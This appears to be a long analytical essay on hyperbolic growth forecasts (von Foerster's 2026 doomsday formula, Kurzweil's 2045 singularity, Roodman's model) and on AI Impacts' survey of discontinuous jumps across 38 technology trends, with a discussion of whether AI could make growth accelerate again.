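The power of 0.99 is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple hyperbola described above. The yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.5% in 1960. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Two weeks later, Science News used the date in a headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

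Von Foerster and colleagues also worked out how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
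|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | about 2% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | about 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | about 1% |

The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that there were still more people in 1994 than the formula predicted, so 1960, which Alexander gives as the last year in which the equations held, is too early for the size of the population. The growth rate, however, peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, when under the formula it should have kept rising. Because population had been running ahead of the curve, the slowdown took about thirty years to bring it below.

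Even if families had stayed large, the formula would have failed soon afterwards. From about 2002 it required growth of more than 4% a year, roughly the fastest any large country has grown through births. It also fails for the distant past, since the paper's own calculation puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted to intensify the debate over population control. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and proposed a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just over two children. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. Women around the world had about five children each on average in 1960 and now have between two and two and a half. China's government used force to reduce births, but in most countries couples chose to have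 smaller families.

### How the loop broke

Alexander, who credits his account largely to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains the hyperbola by a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. His explanation differs a little from that of the 1960 paper, which was about cooperation in general. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer worked out a version based on ideas.

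For most of history, better farming increased the population but didn't make people richer. Families grew until they had used up the extra food, and the larger population then produced more inventors. In the 20th century, parents in richer countries began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Output still rose, but people spent the gains on machines and comforts. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but, as Alexander notes, it can't invent things. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for thousands of years, but this stopped around 1960.

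Christiano suggests that total output stayed on the same accelerating path through the Industrial Revolution. In his account, output in England began to grow faster than the population could around 1650, so the surplus started to raise incomes. Alexander finds the idea fascinating but warns that it depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. He can fit British output to a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850.

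The simplest version of the loop is hard to reconcile with the period after 1960, because the number of researchers kept growing. American research effort has grown far faster than the population since the 1930s, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Alexander accounts for this by adding that a rising share of people became researchers while discoveries became harder to make, which makes the explanation plausible. Rich countries needed more and more researchers just to keep growth steady, and they found them by sending more people to university. They cannot do so forever, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%.

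The evidence for the loop before 1800 is weaker than the neat curves make it look. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people in AD 1, while modern estimates run from about 170 million to 400 million. For the year 1000 it gives about 187 million, while modern estimates start at around 250 million. Estimates of early output are even worse, because nobody recorded world output and economists usually multiply a rough population figure by a rough guess at income per person. If they assume that income per person hardly changed, their output curve just repeats the population curve and adds no new evidence.

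Early figures, even accurate ones, also do very little to narrow down the end date. Alexander describes a graph on which doubling times fall in a nearly straight line towards the early 21st century, and he imagines an ancient Egyptian economist drawing the same line. But the graph measures time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. From 1000 BC, the year 2020 is about 3,020 years away and 2200 is about 3,200, a difference of only 6%, while the population estimates are uncertain by a factor of two. An Egyptian could have worked out that growth was speeding up, but not which century it would become infinite in.

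Better data could therefore move the date a long way or show that a hyperbola doesn't fit. But they are very unlikely to show that growth was as fast before 1500 as after 1800.

### Kurzweil's threshold of a billion

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) relied on computers instead of population. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but argued that a new one then takes over, so overall progress continues. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines by how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

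Kurzweil explains the growth with another feedback loop, in which better computers help engineers design the next generation and success attracts more money. He described the result as double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula rises extremely fast but never reaches infinity, as Kurzweil acknowledged when he wrote that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

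A curve of this kind contains no special date, so Kurzweil had to choose a level of computing power that would count as the Singularity. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, put the event in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines can therefore do 10²⁶ calculations a second.
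3. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together also do about 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second, so each year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil thought that matching human capacity in the early 2030s would not be a profound enough change, but that exceeding it a billionfold would be. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the upheaval should come only at the larger figure. Kurzweil's calculation also counts only hardware. He agreed that software was even more critical and expected brain research to supply it in time, but he did not compare the two rates of progress.

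The date depends heavily on the assumed doubling rate. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and 2045, computing power per dollar must double about every six months. If it doubled once a year, it would reach the threshold in the early 2060s, and if it doubled every two years, in the 2090s.

Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's earlier schedule. In his 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in late 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ at standard precision. That is several hundred times fewer per dollar than he expected, or about fifty times fewer counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use. According to the NZ Herald, Kurzweil repeated the 2045 date in 2024. By then, volunteers had judged fewer than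 half of his forecasts for 2009 and for 2019 to be even weakly true.

He also applied the law to technology in general, claiming that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. His figure of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century comes from this assumption. Ten years at twice today's rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460. The assumption also implies that every century contains 1,024 times as much progress as the one before it, so 1950–2050 would contain about a thousand times as much as 1850–1950. Transistors improved on that scale, but homes, medicine and travel did not. Kurzweil's law may describe computing fairly well, but he gives little reason to think that everything else improves as quickly.

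Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He has fitted many S-curves and argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit. He thinks the seemingly endless exponential growth is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

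Early data cannot settle that argument. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been used up. A quantity at 1% of its limit grows at 99% of its original rate. If the limit is really ten times higher, the same quantity is at 0.1% of it and grows at 99.9%. Historical records are far too imprecise to show the difference.

Modis has misjudged a limit himself. Using figures from the early 2000s, he expected internet use to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had described his forecast as notional and said that new data could change the curve. Still, this limit was fairly easy to forecast, because a share of the population can't exceed 100% and most Americans were already online. One likely reason for the error is that smartphones gave people a cheaper and simpler way to connect.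 If so, a new S-curve started as the old one levelled off, as Kurzweil's theory describes.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

Alexander ends his post by describing how accelerating growth could return. In the old loop, wealth supported more people, who produced more ideas. If AI systems could do research, even without being much cleverer than people, companies could use their wealth to add researchers by building more computers, without waiting for children to grow up. Growth would then pay for more research, which would produce more growth.

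AI systems would have to replace researchers, not merely assist them, because the loop works only if research keeps increasing as spending does. When a reader suggested that AI would help human scientists long before it did science by itself, Alexander agreed but doubted that this help would be enough. If one AI system doubles a scientist's output, a second may add little, because the scientist has only so much time.

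Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose every doubling of technology also doubles the amount of research people can afford, and the first doubling takes ten years.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Years for the first four doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 | Infinitely many doublings within 40 years |
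| 2 times as much | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times as much | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 | Growth slows down |

Explosive growth is therefore possible despite diminishing returns, as long as they are mild enough. They have been mild for computer chips, where research effort per doubling rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or about 14% each time. They look much more severe for the American economy as a whole. Research productivity has halved about every 13 years, and the efficiency of the economy takes more than 40 years to double, so each doubling has needed roughly ten times as much research as the last. AI could still overcome that if it did most kinds of work, because extra output would then pay for more machines in every industry as well as more research.

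In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted an accelerating curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. He included random shocks, so his model produces a range of possible futures. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that steady growth is not a stable state for the world economy, rather than as a literal forecast. Output has grown more slowly in recent decades than the fitted curve implies.

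Roodman's range accounts for random shocks, but not for the chance that the mechanism has changed. If the loop between people and ideas broke in the 1960s, anyone who fits a curve to 12,000 years of data will mistake the sixty years of steady growth since then for a run of unlucky shocks. His result therefore supports the case for explosive growth only if there is separate reason to think AI will restore the loop.

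In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that AI systems will improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. He argues that the decline comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI scientists would face it too.

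That is convincing, but it does not show that returns diminish fast enough to stop the loop. Thorstad himself notes that Roodman's model already includes diminishing returns. He also uses Moore's law as a prime example of falling research productivity, but the rise of 14% per doubling is far below the break-even point in the table.

Thorstad's better argument is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If research works the same way, doubling computing power will produce much less than double the useful research, and the table's starting assumption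 is wrong.

How serious this is depends again on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so the same record can look like fast or slow progress. The loop, however, depends on how much additional research a better system completes.

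Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the other tenth cannot speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Building factories and power stations takes time, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. These limits rule out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects, but they still allow a lot of finite growth, since research that ran ten times faster would complete a century's work in a decade.

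Thorstad's use of von Foerster's curve as a warning has the same problem. A curve can be wrong about growth reaching infinity and still correctly indicate that an enormous change is under way. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and calls the final effect of the acceleration "relatively modest". It is modest compared with infinity, but 11 billion is about seven times the 1900 population of 1.6 billion.

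### How much of the dispute is about facts

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that disputes like these depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about history. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics. The two sides disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology tends to accelerate, advance steadily or stagnate. In their view, science cannot prove any of the answers, and the transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they need to be right about all three.

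The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis fits this description well. Both accept S-curves and much of the same data, and each finds the overall shape he assumed. Fisher and Severini are less convincing about the direction of technology. They say that growth will accelerate if innovations outpace the obstacles to further innovation, and stagnate if the obstacles grow faster. That is close to the comparison in the table above, and economists have measured parts of it. Census data also settled whether von Foerster's formula was right, regardless of what anyone believed about history.

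They argue more convincingly that companies and governments that think advanced AI is inevitable have a reason to race for it, and that the race makes it more likely. Forecasts of an infinite population did not lead people to have more children, but forecasts about computing may help bring about the growth they predict. Kurzweil's 2001 essay mentions a suggestion by Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chip companies planned their products around the next doubling, and for decades their engineers delivered it.

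## How often technologies jump: a study of 38 trends

Chip makers kept Moore's law going with a long series of planned steps, none far ahead of the last. Most technologies may improve this way, or chips may be famous partly because they are unusual. AI Impacts, the project that tested whether world output has ever sped up abruptly, spent about five years looking for technologies that improved in sudden jumps, hoping to learn whether AI was likely to do the same. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 measures of progress, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

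### Finding and measuring a jump

The researchers began by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps, and offering a reward for strong examples. The reward was between $50 and $500 per example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They collected about ninety suggestions but left about fifty unexamined or unfinished, many for lack of data.

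For each case, the researchers needed a measure of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. Its progress could be measured by the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost per dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries, and a new machine might cause a jump in one of these but not the others. The researchers mostly chose measures for which they could find figures, and left out ones that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

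The researchers then estimated how fast each measure had been improving just before each new record. They assumed that progress was either linear (the same amount every year) or exponential, unless it was very clearly something else. They calculated the rate as the average between an early record and the latest one, instead of fitting a line through all the points. If progress seemed to have sped up for good, they started a new trend, but only after two fast steps in a row.

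Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. Subtracting the elapsed time excludes gains that only bring a technology back to its old trend. If nothing improves for a century and one invention then delivers the century's expected gain, there is no discontinuity.

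AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. The size of a jump depends on the earlier rate of progress as much as on the invention. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* counts Rouen Cathedral as a 307-year jump in 1876, although it was less than 4 metres taller than any other structure then standing. AI Impacts compared it with the average growth in height since 10,000 BC, about a centimetre a year.

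To separate such cases from real surprises, a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust", and Rouen Cathedral's did not qualify. The judgment was subjective and followed no statistical rule, but the researchers published their verdict on every jump.

### Ten clear jumps of more than a century

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several measures. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

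These totals have changed since an earlier version of the study, which counted 68 jumps in 17 trends. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected further small corrections but would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

The table shows the ten events. AI Impacts measured some against a linear trend and others against an exponential one. The last column uses an exponential trend for all ten, calculated from the same records.

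| Event | Measure | Old record | New record | Jump found by AI Impacts | Jump on an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m | about 9,000 years | the same |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 years | about 200 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship tonnage | 3,853 | 22,990 | 416 years | the same |
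| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 455 knots | 35,381 knots | 1,335 years | about 12 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 17 km | 42 km | 227 years | about 60 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 years | about 100 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 1,850 ft | 3,501 ft | 132 years | about 54 years |
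| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Power by weight, compared with TNT | about 2 | about 4,500 | about 7,000 years | the same |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 288 knots | about 10,000 knots | about 500 years | about 28 years |
| YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 35 K | 93 K | 140 years | about 34 years |

On average, large robust jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. So even though people had suggested these trends for their jumps, most progress came in other ways, including smaller or less certain jumps. In any one year, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump.

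Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, according to AI Impacts. They were the British warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956, pellets that scientists shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009.

Large robust jumps appear in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), but that percentage depends on how the trends are grouped. The researchers tracked the tallest structure in three different ways, and the Pyramid of Djoser is a jump in all three. If the 38 trends are grouped into the study's 21 subjects, nine subjects (43%) had a large robust jump.

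### Famous inventions and the records they broke

The telegraph's jump of 2,085 years is simple to reproduce. Between 1841 and 1856, the average speed of the fastest ships across the Atlantic rose from 11 knots to 14, or about 0.21 knots a year. In 1858 the first cable could carry a 140-character message at the equivalent of 455 knots. At their earlier rate of improvement, ships would have needed more than 2,000 years to gain the extra 441 knots.

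AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* describes the choice of a 140-character message as somewhat arbitrary, but the choice greatly affects the result. The 1858 cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words from Queen Victoria. At that speed, Grace calculates, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about six weeks, and nobody completed a lasting one until 1866, so most people sending messages across the ocean relied on the post for another eight years.

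The history of bridge spans has many jumps but few clear surprises. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* counts eight record spans (a span is the distance between two supports) as jumps of more than ten years. Five remained jumps when the researchers fitted other straight lines to the data. But the data follow neither a line nor an exponential closely, so Grace judged only the George Washington Bridge to be clearly unusual.

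The record for the longest bridge span had been rising by about 12 feet a year for a century when the George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931. The new bridge added 1,651 feet, virtually doubling the record, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers. Its chief engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a new theory that the weight of a long deck helps to hold it steady, so the deck could be much thinner for its length. The site also mattered, because a long bridge between Manhattan and New Jersey was worth a great deal of money. It later became the busiest road bridge in the world.

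The size of the Eiffel Tower's jump depends on which earlier buildings it is compared with. The tower was 300 metres tall, 131 metres more than the Washington Monument, which had set the record five years before. It was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had risen only about 164 metres in nearly 12,000 years. It was 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure still standing.

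The gap arises because Lincoln Cathedral lost its 160-metre spire in the 16th century. Later buildings could then set the record for structures still standing at lower heights, and that record rose by 22 metres in the decade before 1884. Because this record was already rising faster, the same tower is a smaller jump relative to the earlier trend. AI Impacts counts only the 54-year jump as robust, though that comparison also depends on a recent trend with only four data points.

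Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The first one, mercury, had to be below 4.2 kelvin, just above absolute zero. Researchers raised the record by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986, when it reached 35. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out anything much above 30. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO worked at 93 kelvin, so it could be cooled with cheap liquid nitrogen, and by 1988 the record was around 125. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the new rate as 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old one.

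Grace thinks the new rate of progress may matter more than the jump itself. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump should expect fast progress to continue for a while, though perhaps not for long. For example, the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the tallest 146.5 metres high, and then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

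Some of the most famous inventions caused no clear jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is reputed to have transformed the American South. AI Impacts estimates that it put cotton cleaned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are poor. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, probably because records of the machines between them are missing. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin, and people were still using other methods sixty years after it.

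Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell enormously in the 20th century, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years between 1916 and 2015, even though penicillin was introduced in that period. The steepest fall began slightly before penicillin was in wide use. Doctors already had an arsenic-based drug that worked, and penicillin may not have been much more effective in patients who completed their treatment. It was far less unpleasant to take, so more patients probably completed treatment. A measure of suffering during treatment might show a jump that the death rate does not, but nobody kept such figures. Even by that measure, treatment was already improving quickly, since doctors had recently been using mercury or giving patients malaria.

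Gaps in the records can create an apparent jump, as with optical fibre, which carries data as light. Engineers often rate a cable by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance the signal travels before it needs boosting. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), fibre is 27 years ahead of an exponential trend on this measure. But the data include only the main types of system. AI Impacts thinks the best copper cables were probably within a factor of two of the first useful fibres, which would make the real jump about six years. The jump also disappears if the growth rate was rising exponentially, which fits the data better. In 2023 AI Impacts warned that this page had uncorrected errors but thought the conclusion would still hold.

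### The fitted curve can decide the answer

Ship size is the clearest example of how much the number of jumps depends on the choice of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the largest ships of Britain's Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. Their tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, has eleven jumps of more than ten years when compared with a trend that is linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards, but none when compared with a hyperbolic trend. The biggest of the eleven is 77 years, for HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armoured warships with an iron hull.

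The hyperbola that AI Impacts used is:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. Like von Foerster's formula for population, this one reaches infinity at a finite date, around 1869.

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, was about six times as large as any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no long record of passenger ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the navy's ships, which were almost as large as the largest passenger ship of 1855. The ship was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

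We learn little about the ship from those 11 years. A hyperbola that starts at 1,522 tons in 1637 and reaches infinity in 1869 gives about 3,900 tons for 1855, very close to the true figure. It gives about 9,400 tons for 1868 and reaches the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons in the last month before it becomes infinite. The hyperbola removes the jump by predicting every larger size by 1869, so no ship in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early, even one a hundred times larger.

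Ships did not follow the trend that reaches infinity in 1869, and about forty years passed before anyone built one longer than the *Great Eastern*. But the exponential trend is also a poor guide to what people in 1858 should have expected, because it averages growth over more than two centuries and the navy's ships had recently been growing faster. Between 1832 and 1855 the record rose about 1.6% a year. At that rate the *Great Eastern* was about 110 years early, which is probably the fairest of the three figures. The ship was still a surprise, but a much smaller one than 416 years suggests.

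In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere had the same difficulty with records for the fastest journey round the world. He found about four jumps when he compared the records with a straight line, but an exponential or hyperbolic curve fitted them better.

The sizes of the ten large robust jumps also depend on the trend chosen. AI Impacts measured seven of them against a straight line. It thought a line more likely in each case, but gave an exponential curve a weight of 20% to 48%. On an exponential trend, five of the seven shrink to less than a century. The second telegraph shrinks most, from 1,335 years to about 12, because the first cable had already multiplied the speed of messages by 32, and an exponential trend that includes that cable predicts further gains of that kind.

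All ten jumps exceed ten years on either curve, so the finding that technologies sometimes jump is fairly secure. But the number of jumps of more than a century could be ten or five, depending on which of the two simple curves is used, and the records often aren't enough to choose between them.

### Discontinuities in patents

Scholars of innovation use the word "discontinuity" differently. In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson applied it to innovations so much cheaper or better in performance that no improvement in the older technology could compete. A later group of researchers looked for a five- to tenfold improvement in performance or a 30–50% cut in cost.

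These definitions measure the size of a step but don't account for how fast the field was already improving. A tenfold gain is more than 230 years of progress in a field that improves 1% a year, but only about nine years in one that improves 30% a year, which is too little to count as even a moderate jump under AI Impacts' rule.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, gave up on performance and looked at knowledge. They treat patents as points in a network, with a link wherever one patent cites another. Chains of influential patents form what they call main paths. A discontinuity, in their sense, is an invention that joins separate paths and whose ideas then persist in later patents. They tried five formulas for finding one, and the best was:

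strength = paths ÷ (1 + citations + paths) × persistence

"Paths" is the number of main paths that meet at the patent, and "citations" is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites. "Persistence" measures how much of its knowledge survives in later patents. A patent that joins three paths, cites two earlier patents and has a persistence of 0.8 has a strength of 3/6 × 0.8, or 0.4. A patent with the same persistence that continues a single path and cites eight earlier patents scores only 0.08. Dividing by citations prevents a patent from scoring well just because it cites many earlier ones.

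To test the formulas, Park and Magee simulated networks of 600 to 30,000 patents and added one artificial discontinuity to each. The best formula ranked it among the top three patents 96–99% of the time. They also tested the formula on real patents for magnetic data storage, where it gave high ranks to three patents behind a type of sensor that experts already regarded as a breakthrough for hard disks. The simulation is a weaker test than it looks, because the artificial patent had exactly the features that the formula scores highly. The test on real patents adds only a little evidence, because it covered a single field with three known answers.

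A technology can meet either of the two definitions without meeting the other. The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump in size, but a bigger ship doesn't have to combine separate lines of research. A patent can change the direction of a whole field while performance continues on its old trend.

Park and Magee wrote that no known results showed statistically reliable jumps in performance, and that performance in every field they knew of improved exponentially over the long run. They thought apparent jumps could come from missing data, especially in fast-moving fields where a few unrecorded years can contain a lot of progress. Optical fibre and the early cotton gins fit that explanation well, but the atomic bomb does not, because missing records could not explain a rise from 2 to 4,500. Their view also covers fields in which many people keep improving the same thing, whereas AI Impacts included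 records such as the altitude of artillery shells, which few people were trying to raise.

### From chosen examples to a base rate

AI Impacts started with cases that people already thought were sudden, so we can't conclude that about a third of all technologies jump by a century. Its researchers say that the results give at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The bound is loose because some errors would make the count too low. The researchers covered only part of the history of several trends and may have missed jumps in the rest, and poor early data can make a real jump impossible to confirm.

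Sempere later sought a less biased sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so estimated that about four of the 50, or 8%, had a large robust jump.

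The guess of a third has some support. Eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with subjects that AI Impacts had studied. He thought big jumps were plausible in seven of them, and AI Impacts found large robust jumps in three. With so few cases, the true share could easily be a fifth or a half.

Sempere avoided the bias of choosing cases by their suddenness, but his method has other biases. He relied on his own impressions instead of data, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. Wikipedia's editors list inventions that became important, so failed and forgotten technologies are missing. An entry such as "aviation" or "petroleum" covers a whole industry, and at least one part of it is likely to have jumped at some time.

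The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah went through all 12 of Sempere's big jumps. He warned that he knew little about most of the technologies, and he often disagreed about what to measure.

| Technology | Shah's view |
|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | A new ability, but few people had been working on it and it had little effect at first |
| Atomic bombs and spaceflight | New abilities that came from new physical methods, after enormous effort |
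| Petroleum | Use rose quickly, but the better question is whether heating or travel suddenly improved |
| Printing | A real jump, partly because little effort had gone into better ways of making books |
| Rockets | Sounds like a real jump, but he wanted figures |
| Aluminium | Probably a real jump |
| Radar | More effort brought more progress, as one would expect |
| Radio | Very fast progress through frequent innovations |
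| Cars | Production sped up, which is unsurprising in a new industry |
| Transistors | No jump, since the type in question was slower and less reliable at first |
| PCR, a way of copying DNA | A new ability that almost nobody had been trying to achieve |

Shah's point about petroleum applies widely. Even when a new product is only slightly better than the one it replaces, its sales can rise from almost nothing to millions within a few years. Sales then jump while the service people get from it improves gradually, so the service is a better measure than sales of how suddenly life changed.

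Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. But the chance of a jump at a particular moment is much smaller. If a field lasts a hundred years and its jump is equally likely to fall in any decade, a 24% chance over the century means a 2.4% chance in each decade. People who use these base rates to forecast a sudden change at a specific stage of a technology need the smaller number, or a specific reason to expect the jump then.

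Another reader of the survey doubted that counting jumps helps. This reader argued that with enough hindsight and archives, historians can make almost any development look continuous, even if the people it affected had no warning. The example was large ships and Tokugawa Japan, whose rulers had restricted foreign contact for two centuries. British warships grew by a few per cent at a time, but Japan met the result all at once when American steam warships arrived in 1853. The reader is right that gradual change can feel sudden to the people it affects, but a forecaster who can see the records still benefits from knowing whether they are smooth.

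### When jumps seem more likely

Jumps were far more common in trends that tracked what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower, which are useful but not the main purpose of the product. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22, which included deaths from syphilis and the energy of particle accelerators, averaged 0.7.

One likely reason is that hardly anyone was trying to push these features as far as possible. Most shipowners wanted a profitable ship rather than the largest one possible. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* far larger than the market required. The ship never filled its holds, lost money for years, and ended up laying telegraph cables, including the 1866 transatlantic cable. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, was inaccurate and fired a small payload.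 Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but wasn't worth building until the German army wanted to frighten Parisians.

Selection may also explain part of the difference. People notice tall towers and huge ships, so they suggest them for study, and lengths and weights are easy to find in old records. AI Impacts had only three trends in overall value for money. None showed a jump, but all three were hard to measure.

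Shah's explanation is that when many people have worked on a problem for a long time, they have already found the easy improvements. Before printing, he notes, Europeans may have spent about 25,000 person-years annually copying some 50,000 manuscripts, but presumably far less on finding a better method, so a single good idea could make a large difference. Chess programs and image recognition, the two AI subjects in the study, had many people working on them and showed no jump of more than ten years. However, Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question, and Atlantic crossings are a counterexample. Shipping lines had competed for eighty years to make the fastest crossing, and an aeroplane still beat them by a factor of four.

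New physical principles may also cause jumps. The atomic bomb released a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and YBCO belonged to a newly discovered family of superconductors that the accepted theory did not explain. But most discoveries in basic science produce no jump in anything people measure. The eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially jumpy, and particle accelerators improved smoothly on all three measures AI Impacts checked.

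Thresholds explain some jumps better than effort or new science does. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, the record for the fastest crossing reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed all at once. This was a real jump for anyone who wanted to cross an ocean, though aircraft designers would have seen no jump in the speed of aeroplanes.

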